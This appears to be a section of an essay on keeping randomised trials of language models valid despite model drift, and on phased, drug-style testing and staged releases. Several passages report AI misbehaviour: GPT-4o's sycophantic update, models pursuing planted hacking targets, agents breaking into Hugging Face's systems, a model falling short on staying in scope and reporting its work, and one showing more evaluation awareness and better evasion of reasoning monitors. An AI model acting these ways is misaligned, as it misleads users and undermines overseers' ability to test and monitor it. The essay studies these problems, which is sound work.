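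A gradual release can have a similar effect. If paying subscribers get an update first, and the keenest participants are the ones who subscribe, comparing the old version with the new one also means comparing less keen participants with keener ones.

### How often do hosted models change?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known claim of drift. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that the model had become less intelligent.

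The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version called almost any number prime, and the June version called almost any number composite, so neither could do the task. The June version also seemed worse at programming, largely because it put formatting marks around its code and the researchers' software counted these as errors. Its behaviour had changed, but the tests didn't show that it had lost any ability.

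That criticism is right about ability, but the change would still matter to someone running a trial, because participants experience a model's behaviour. A program that ran GPT-4's code without editing it would have failed in June, whatever the reason for the change. Chauvin and colleagues add that the two versions were openly different, so the comparison was not evidence of an unannounced change.

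Chauvin's team looked for silent changes directly. They monitored 189 *endpoints*, the addresses at which providers serve particular models to other software. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate even when nobody has altered the model, partly because other users' requests share the hardware. The team therefore averaged them over 24 hourly replies and compared each average with the next. If a_i and b_i are the averages for token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens, the statistic is

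S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|.

The team flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. In more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will occur during a three-month trial of one endpoint.

The risk of a model changing during a trial differs greatly between providers. The team found no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, which they observed for a combined 6.9 years. By the rule of three, the true rate there is probably below 0.43 changes per endpoint a year, which is equivalent to a chance of less than about 10% in three months. Microsoft's Azure service had two changes on four endpoints, one of them on GPT-4o. Surprisingly, 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download,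 when hosting companies were running them for customers.

No provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius, one of the hosts, replied that it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 changes may not matter to users. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how a chatbot responds to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When they tested the same endpoint two months apart, they found what they call a complete reversal in behaviour. The model names they used were "latest" pointers, so the model behind a name could change at any time without the name showing when.

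*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly the judgements of gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated snapshot, influenced other AI agents. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update to the model the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the software that read the model's answers could also produce eight exact zeros, and the size of the difference doesn't show which explanation is right.

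Measuring drift also requires a baseline, because a model can answer the same question differently on the same day. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that in the 2023 study, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) re-sent prompts about moral dilemmas days to weeks later. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8%, and GPT-5.6 Luna only 85.6%.

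Drift probably doesn't explain Luna's figure. Drift should make agreement fall over time, but Luna's answers agreed 82.5% of the time after about three days and 85.7% after about two weeks. Its average position on the dilemmas also barely moved. Huang did find a change in Claude Sonnet 4.6 over seven weeks, although the model's identifier stayed the same. The model's tendency to favour the option printed first shifted by about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1, though this estimate comes from only 11 matched groups.

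Chatbots that search the web can also change their answers because the web changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots score the same political actions repeatedly in the weeks before the US midterm elections. After 25 days, the scores from Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus had changed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. Some of that change may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, the two Opus settings differed by only 0.38 points on the same day, so a researcher who tested them in different weeks could mistake a change over time for an effect of the setting.

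### Fixing the version and watching for changes

Using a dated snapshot, or *pinning* the model, prevents the largest changes and usually takes little effort. It works only if the provider keeps the snapshot available until the trial ends. Paskov's interviewees wanted providers to guarantee this, to label whole system configurations as well as models, and to let researchers use old snapshots through secure facilities. Providers would pay for this and gain little. Pinning can also raise an ethical problem. If the provider fixes a dangerous fault during the trial, a team that stays on the old snapshot keeps exposing participants to it.

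Researchers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no provider can alter it. But they have to pay for hardware, and the model may be weaker than the ones people normally use. Renting the same model from a hosting company is easier, but the changes that Chauvin's team found suggest that this gives up much of the protection.

Many providers return a model identifier with each reply. The trial's software can store it for every call and stop the session if it changes. This check takes almost no effort and can reveal that a pointer has moved to another dated version. It won't reveal a new filter or system prompt, or a change like the one in Huang's seven-week comparison.

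*Sentinel prompts* are a fixed set that researchers send at regular intervals to see whether the answers change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the model hasn't changed, so the tester has to balance false alarms, missed changes and cost. At the usual 5% threshold, 90 daily checks would give four or five false alarms on average.

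Repeatedly running ordinary benchmark questions can be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues describe an earlier project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own test, which uses a one-letter prompt, costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices and can detect a change as small as one step of further training. But only 23% of the working endpoints they checked on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return the probabilities required for the test. The test also can't show what changed or whether the change matters.

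Sentinel prompts, which researchers rerun to detect model changes, should include some related to the trial's outcome. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists three common consequences of an update: lower accuracy, refusal of requests the model used to answer, and output that other software can no longer read. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 10%, a researcher needs about 135 different prompts before the change and 135 after it. Researchers also have to send the prompts through the same app, account type and settings that participants use.

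None of these methods stops a provider from updating a consumer app, but researchers can limit the effect on their results by *randomising within time blocks*, which means assigning equal numbers to each arm within every day or week. In the training example, both arms would then have gained 6 points from the model change, and the trial would have shown that the training didn't help.

Researchers can also estimate the effect separately before and after an update. This recovers the effects of 10 and 2 points in the first example, but imprecisely. If the standard error of the overall effect is 2 points, it is 2.8 for each half of the trial and 4 for the difference between the halves, so a fall of 8 points would barely be significant. The trial also didn't randomise when people joined, so later recruits may have benefited less for reasons unrelated to the update.

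### The pinned model and the product

Researchers usually reach a pinned model through an API, which lets their software send prompts directly. Most people use an app, which adds its own system prompt and filters. To see how much this difference matters, Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model (GPT-4o or GPT-5) and route (API or ChatGPT). Another model played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand.

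GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much sycophancy, escalation and other harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 differed less between the two, and showed more harmful behaviour in the app. The samples are small, and the human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours). But if the direction of the difference depends on the model, researchers can't simply adjust an API result to predict what the app will do.

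Whether to pin the model depends on what the trial is meant to estimate. Researchers who want to learn how one version of a model affects people should pin that version and accept that it may differ from the product. If they want to learn what happens to people who use ChatGPT this autumn, they should test ChatGPT, including any updates, and report the trial's dates. A team with enough money can do both by running the main trial in the app and sending a sample of participants' messages to a pinned model for comparison.

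### When the paper is older than the product

Even if the model never changes during a trial, a newer one may replace it before the results are published. The Oxford team's paper appeared more than a year after its data collection ended. Tao and colleagues built PreA, the hospital chatbot, on a model they call "GPT-4.0 mini". They registered the PreA trial in 2024 and published it in January 2026.

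Thomas's team measured a pace of about one model release every ten days. At that pace, five or six new models would appear during an eight-week trial like Hong's. Model-only experiments are quicker, but new releases can affect them too. GPT-5.4 came out a month after Gringras collected the main data for IatroBench.

A researcher can rerun a benchmark on a new model, but a human trial needs new people. One of Paskov's interviewees described reviewers who ask why a team didn't also test another model, even though that would have meant recruiting another group.

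### Trials that add and drop models

A *platform trial* keeps running while researchers add new treatments and drop old ones under one set of rules. RECOVERY, the British trial of COVID-19 treatments, compared many drugs with usual care this way. A platform trial of language models could recruit people continuously, add each important release as an arm, and drop models that nobody uses any more. With 100 people per arm, testing four models against one shared comparison arm would take 500 people, compared with 800 for four separate trials.

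Researchers need to compare the people using each model with a comparison group that took part at the same time. Suppose the comparison group averages 60 in the first half of the year and 66 in the second, because people are learning to use the AI built into their ordinary software. People using a model added at midyear average 70, so its effect is 4 points. Comparing them with the whole year's average of 63 would overstate the effect as 7 points. The organisers also need long-term funding and a steady supply of participants, which few research teams have.

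A *bridging study* is a smaller study that tests whether an earlier result still holds. Drug regulators use the term for studies that help extend results from one country's patients to another's. With a language model, the cheapest version needs no new participants. Researchers replay messages from the old trial to the new model, and blinded graders compare the two sets of replies. The comparison is most informative for first messages, because participants wrote their later messages in response to the old model's replies.

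A bridging study with people is harder to keep small. If researchers compare the two models directly, they need about four times as many people per arm to detect that the new model has only half the old one's effect as they needed to detect the old effect. A small study can show that an effect has collapsed or reversed, but not that it has stayed the same.

*Statistical borrowing* combines the old trial with the new one and gives the old result less weight the more the versions may differ. Let τ be the typical change in the effect from one version to the next. The weights are

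w_old = 1 / (SE_old² + τ²) and w_new = 1 / SE_new².

Suppose the old trial found an effect of 10 points with a standard error of 2, and a new study a quarter the size finds 4 points with a standard error of 4.

| Assumed τ | Combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the versions have the same effect) | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 points | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| So large that the old trial gets no weight | 4.0 | 4.0 |

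The estimate here depends more on the choice of τ than on the new participants' data, and two trials provide almost no information about τ. Researchers should fix τ before they see the new results and report the estimate under several values. A series of trials on successive models would eventually show how much the effect tends to change, which is another reason to run a platform.

### Approving changes in advance

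The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical software that will change after it reaches the market. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with its product. The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, calls for the plan to include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

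Researchers could write a similar plan for a long trial. It might allow a move to the provider's next snapshot if, on a fixed set of cases, the new version gives no more dangerous answers than the old one and loses less than two points of accuracy. By Singh's calculation for compressed models, the accuracy test would need nearly 2,000 questions, or more if the two versions disagreed more often. The plan would pause recruitment after any other change to the model.

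The FDA's approach assumes that the manufacturer controls the changes. A company that builds a medical chatbot on another firm's hosted model can't promise what that firm will do. The company can test each new snapshot before adopting it, as *Test Before You Deploy* recommends, but only if the old one stays available in the meantime.

### When does an old result still apply?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as "informative about a specific configuration", not about AI in general. This is a sensible default, but taken literally it would make nearly every trial useless within months. Whether a result still holds for a new model depends on what produced the result and whether that has changed.

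Results that depend on users' habits should last longer than results that depend on a model's weaknesses. Many people in the Oxford trial left important symptoms out of their first message, and they would probably do so with a newer model too. But the rest of the conversation could be quite different if the newer model asks about the missing symptoms. A finding that models recommend the wrong laboratory materials, as in Hong's trial, could be out of date when the next model is released.

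A benefit measured with an older model is not necessarily a minimum for newer ones, because a newer model can be worse in some respects. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open models on benchmarks of trustworthiness. Scores changed by 8.0 points on average, against about 2.2 expected from chance, and 19 of the 40 changes were for the worse. METR's estimates also changed from a slowdown to a speed-up between its two trials, although the people and tasks had changed as well as the tools.

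Sometimes a test that suited an older model doesn't suit a newer one. In small follow-up tests, Gringras found that GPT-4o's answers to patients were 0.82 points worse than its answers to doctors. With GPT-5.2, blank answers reversed the gap, and with GPT-5.4, the answers to doctors were 1.27 points worse. All 14 of GPT-5.4's blank answers had hit the token limit, so the reversal may reflect a limit that no longer suited the newer models rather than a change in how they respond to doctors.

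A trial that finds a dangerous capability stays informative much longer than one that finds none. If a model without safeguards helps novices make a weapon, it is prudent to assume that a more capable successor without safeguards will help them too. A finding of no detectable help becomes less reliable as models and people's skill in using them improve, as both have since Hong's trial, for example.

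## Could language models be tested in phases, as drugs are?

A human trial can take months, and developers release new models faster than researchers can run trials. Drug companies also have far more candidates than they can test in large trials, so they test each drug in phases, starting with a few people and continuing only if the results justify exposing more.

### What each phase decides

Before phase 1, a company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals.

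| Phase | Usual number of people | Main question | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? | Serious side effects at doses too low to be useful |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its common side effects? | No sign of benefit, or side effects that outweigh it |
| 3 | Hundreds to thousands of patients, usually randomised | Does it do better than a placebo or the standard treatment? | No convincing benefit, or too much harm |
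| 4 | Patients who take it after approval | Does it cause rare or slow harm in ordinary use? | Harm serious enough to withdraw it |

The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass phase 3. Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 23 reach phase 3 and six or seven pass it. The first two phases therefore make about 77 large trials unnecessary.

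This saving depends on early results predicting later ones, which they may not do for language models. In the Oxford trial, a model's exam scores poorly predicted how well people did with its help. Finding dangerous advice in a laboratory test is still a good reason to stop, but passing the test is weak evidence of what users will do.

### A framework for medical AI, and a version for chatbots

Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, adapted the phases of drug testing to health care software. In phase 0, developers study what users need, check the data and build a prototype. Phase 1 is a search for good settings rather than a safe dose, such as how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer cases, and how much information to show a doctor at once. In phase 2, the intended users try the software, and researchers measure intermediate outcomes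 such as whether decisions follow treatment guidelines. Phase 3 is a clinical trial of health outcomes, and phase 4 is monitoring after release.

The framework compares clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't, rather than pitting clinicians against the tool. That is the right comparison for software meant to assist people. Park and colleagues also say that developers ideally should not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases. All six worked for IBM, which sold AI for health care at the time. The main gap is that the framework sets no threshold for stopping development, so a developer could complete every phase with poor results.

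Some later proposals for language models don't put every product through every phase. Luca Righetti's plan for weapons risks, for example, relies on benchmarks between periodic human trials. A phased plan for a single product would need explicit stopping rules. The table gives examples, with illustrative limits, for a chatbot that advises people on whether to see a doctor.

| Stage | Entry condition | Outcome | Stop if |
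|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests, no users | A fixed version and a written statement of its intended use | Dangerous answers in 3,000 varied cases | There is even one |
| Supervised use: 300 people, with a clinician checking every reply before they see it | No dangerous answers in the laboratory | Conversations in which the clinician blocks a dangerous reply | There are two or more |
| Randomised comparison with people's usual sources of advice | At most one such conversation, and a registered plan | Share of people who choose the right level of care | The confidence interval includes a loss of 5 points or more, or serious harms pass a preset limit |
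| Monitored release | The randomised comparison has ruled out that loss | Serious incidents, and changes in the model's behaviour | Incidents pass a preset limit, or the model changes in a way the plan doesn't cover |

By the rule of three, 3,000 cases without a failure suggest a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate in conversations with real people were also 1 in 1,000, two or more failures in 300 conversations would occur only about 4% of the time, so two failures would be good evidence that the laboratory cases were too easy. If 44% of people choose correctly with or without the chatbot, the randomised stage would need about 1,200 people per arm for an 80% chance of passing.

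### Turning a roll-out into an experiment

Developers can learn more from a gradual release if they plan it as a study. Several designs suit different points in the roll-out.

In *silent running*, a model receives real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. A hospital could run a triage model alongside its nurses for a month and compare both with the patients' eventual diagnoses. This measures the model's accuracy without affecting anyone's care, but it can't show what the nurses would do with the advice. With a chatbot, researchers can silently test only the next reply in each conversation, because the user never responds to it. With an agent, they also have to simulate the tools, since actions such as deleting a file have effects even if nobody reads the agent's output.

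An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what the two groups do. It gives a fair estimate of the average effect on whatever the company records, for those users, over the days or weeks of the test. It misses harms that appear later and anything the company doesn't record. Companies sometimes let each user try both versions, which needs fewer people, but Park and colleagues warn that effects of the first version can carry over to the second.

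A *limited release* gives a new model to a small group first. It is an experiment if the company chooses the group at random and also tracks people outside it. Usually the group consists of volunteers, subscribers or approved organisations, who differ from everyone else, so the release mainly limits the damage. Suppose a fault seriously harms 1 user in 10,000. A release to 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A release to 30,000 has a 95% chance and would harm about three people, whereas releasing the model to 500 million people at once would harm about 50,000. The release to 30,000 helps only if somebody notices the three cases and connects them to the model.

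In a *stepped-wedge trial*, every group eventually gets the model, but in random order. This suits an employer or health service that has already decided to adopt the model and can't install it everywhere at once. In the invented example below, the model raises an office's score by 5 points, and scores also rise by 2 points a month for other reasons. Scores from offices that have the model are in bold.

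| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 60 | **67** | **69** | **71** |
| Office B | 60 | 62 | **69** | **71** |
| Office C | 60 | 62 | 64 | **71** |

Scores with the model average 69.7 and scores without it 61.3, so a simple comparison gives an effect of 8.3 points. That is too high because most of the scores with the model come from later months. Comparing offices within the same month gives the correct effect of 5 points in months 2 and 3. Months 1 and 4 allow no such comparison, and after month 4 every office has the model, so the trial can't measure long-term effects. If the effect grows with practice, the analysis also has to account for Office A having used the model longer than Office B. A real trial would need many more than three offices.

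A *natural experiment* uses a change that the researchers didn't arrange. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. Suppose programmers' weekly output fell from 50 to 44 units in Italy and from 48 to 46 in France over those weeks. The estimated effect of losing ChatGPT is

(44 − 50) − (46 − 48) = −4.

Subtracting the French change removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, such as a holiday. The estimate is wrong if output in the two countries would have changed differently without the block. Because some Italians will have found a way around the block, the estimate also measures the block's effect rather than the effect of having no access to ChatGPT.

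Some staggered releases don't provide a natural experiment. In October 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 to paying ChatGPT users a day before free users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. Paying users got one model, GPT-6 Sol, and free users got another, GPT-6 Luna, so comparing the two groups would introduce selection bias. The one-day gap was also too short to measure much.

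### The GPT-4o update that passed its A/B test

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an update that was strongly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's usual checks did not prevent the release. These checks were automated tests on fixed datasets, safety tests, hands-on use by experts, and finally an A/B test on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly raise sycophancy as a concern, and none of the pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well to it.

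The roll-out finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem. On Monday, it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the experts. OpenAI also concluded that it should have listened to them. But the A/B test probably did measure accurately whether people liked the new version. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the company's A/B tests also use those ratings. A test of whether users approve of a model can't reveal that training it to win their approval has made it too agreeable.

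Measuring a different outcome could have revealed the fault with little effort. Suppose the old version flatters users in 5% of conversations and the new one in 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, blinded graders would need about 430 conversations from each version, each with a different user. That is a small number for a product of this size, although someone would have had to think of measuring flattery first. The experts' unease was a reason to check, before the release, whether the tests lacked an important measure.

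OpenAI also reports that several changes in the update looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination. Testing each change separately can't detect such an interaction. The company presents this explanation only as an early assessment, and it published no figures from the A/B test.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and announce even small updates. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers would try a model early and give feedback. Volunteers may find faults that staff overlook, but without a comparison group they can't show that a new version is worse than the old one. Flattery may also affect people who volunteer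 to test chatbots less than it affects vulnerable users.

### Staged access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next well-documented release with restricted access was GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. Astra was the first model that the company had classified as Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed the model's release and parts of its development while staff strengthened the safeguards.

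The published tests compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In one, staff gave the models the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper limit for Astra's rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation resembles silent running because it uses real work without letting the model affect it.

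These were controlled comparisons of two models, but the staged access that followed was not an experiment, because people got access based on what they paid or who they were. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved cybersecurity users, got Astra first. Business and Pro customers began getting it a day later, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then admit more approved defenders. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts describes a test that randomly assigned users to Astra or an older model, though the company may have run one without publishing it.

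Later releases followed the same pattern. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in security work, to some approved clients first and planned to admit the rest over the following weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, and most kinds of paying subscriber could use it at once, with tighter default limits on risky cybersecurity requests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A version that refuses fewer such requests was to go only to a smaller, separately approved group, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

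OpenAI also made a decision much like stopping a drug between phases. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model fell short of its standards for staying within authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. This shows that a developer will sometimes act on a bad result. But OpenAI set the standards, ran the tests and made the decision itself, whereas a drug company has to convince a regulator.

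The access limits served their purpose of reducing the number of people who could misuse Astra. The company could also have used them to test whether access helps security teams fix more flaws. Suppose 2,000 approved teams apply and the company has room for 500 in the first month. If it chooses the 500 by lottery, it can compare how many flaws they fix with how many the waiting teams fix. Teams that urgently need access could skip the lottery and be left out of the comparison.

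### What the law requires

No major AI law requires randomised evidence before a developer releases a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but lets them choose the study design. A voluntary EU code of practice lists human uplift studies among the methods developers can use. The California and New York laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and assessments.

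US law is much stricter about drugs than about chatbots. Since 1962, drug companies have had to support claims of effectiveness with "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which usually means randomised trials. A chatbot marketed for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a medical device, and the FDA can then require clinical evidence. But many devices reach the market because they are similar enough to an existing one, often without a new clinical trial. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside these rules if its developer doesn't market it for a medical purpose, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

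### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Phased drug testing depends on the product staying the same from one phase to the next, but a chatbot may change between the laboratory and the release. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their framework, noting that software that keeps learning may need several phases repeated at once. Developers also replace models quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so an eight-week trial would have left only 19 days for recruitment and analysis.

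Phase 1 drug trials set a dose, but people decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot. A developer could impose a daily limit, although few users would welcome one. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, while people use the same chatbot for homework, tax returns and grief. Doctors often prescribe drugs for unapproved uses too, which narrows the difference, but no developer could run a phase 3 trial for everything people ask a chatbot to do.

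The people harmed by a model may never have used it. A trial that follows users will miss the victims of a fraud or cyberattack that the model made easier. Some drugs also harm people who don't take them. Heavy use of antibiotics, for example, breeds resistant bacteria, and trials of individual patients are poor at measuring that too. But unlike a drug in a test tube, an AI agent can harm outsiders while it is still being tested in the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cybersecurity test. The first stage of testing a capable agent therefore needs containment as well as measurement.

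Early stages may also become less informative as models improve. The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than the previous one, which weakens laboratory tests. The card also reports that the new model was better in some tests at evading the systems that monitor its written reasoning, which weakens monitoring after release.

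Developers can roll back a hosted model quickly, as OpenAI did when it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but a patient can't undo a dose already taken. This is a reasonable argument for accepting less evidence before a small, closely monitored release. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, which developers can't recall, or to irreversible harms.

### Testing by use, risk or size of change

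Regulators could require trials for particular uses instead of putting every model through every phase. A company that sells a chatbot for health advice would have to test it on people seeking health advice, while a tool that drafts marketing copy would not need a trial. This would keep the number of trials manageable and give each one a clear outcome. A company could avoid a trial by selling its product for no particular purpose, but regulators could prevent this by checking usage records to see what people actually use the product for.

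Another approach is to require more evidence as the possible harm grows. OpenAI's risk framework already does this for a few catastrophic dangers, and the Critical rating led to the extra tests and limits for Astra. But tiers protect only against the dangers on the list. In April 2025, sycophancy wasn't considered a reason to block a launch, even though a model with hundreds of millions of users can do a lot of harm without helping anyone build a weapon.

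Developers could also match the testing to the size of the change, as change control plans do for medical software. A minor update might need only laboratory tests and an A/B test, while a new model would need a human trial. But it is hard to decide which updates are minor, and the developer's own description is a poor guide. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" after releasing a GPT-4o update that it had expected to be fairly subtle.

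A better guide is how much the model's answers change on a fixed set of realistic conversations, including some about emotional and medical problems. If they barely change, the results of the earlier human trial probably still apply. If the new version asks different questions, refuses different requests or agrees with users more often, the developer should repeat the supervised stage and use the results to decide whether a new randomised trial is necessary. This comparison would miss changes in behaviour that the conversations don't cover, so the developer also needs to add conversations from real use regularly and monitor the model after release.
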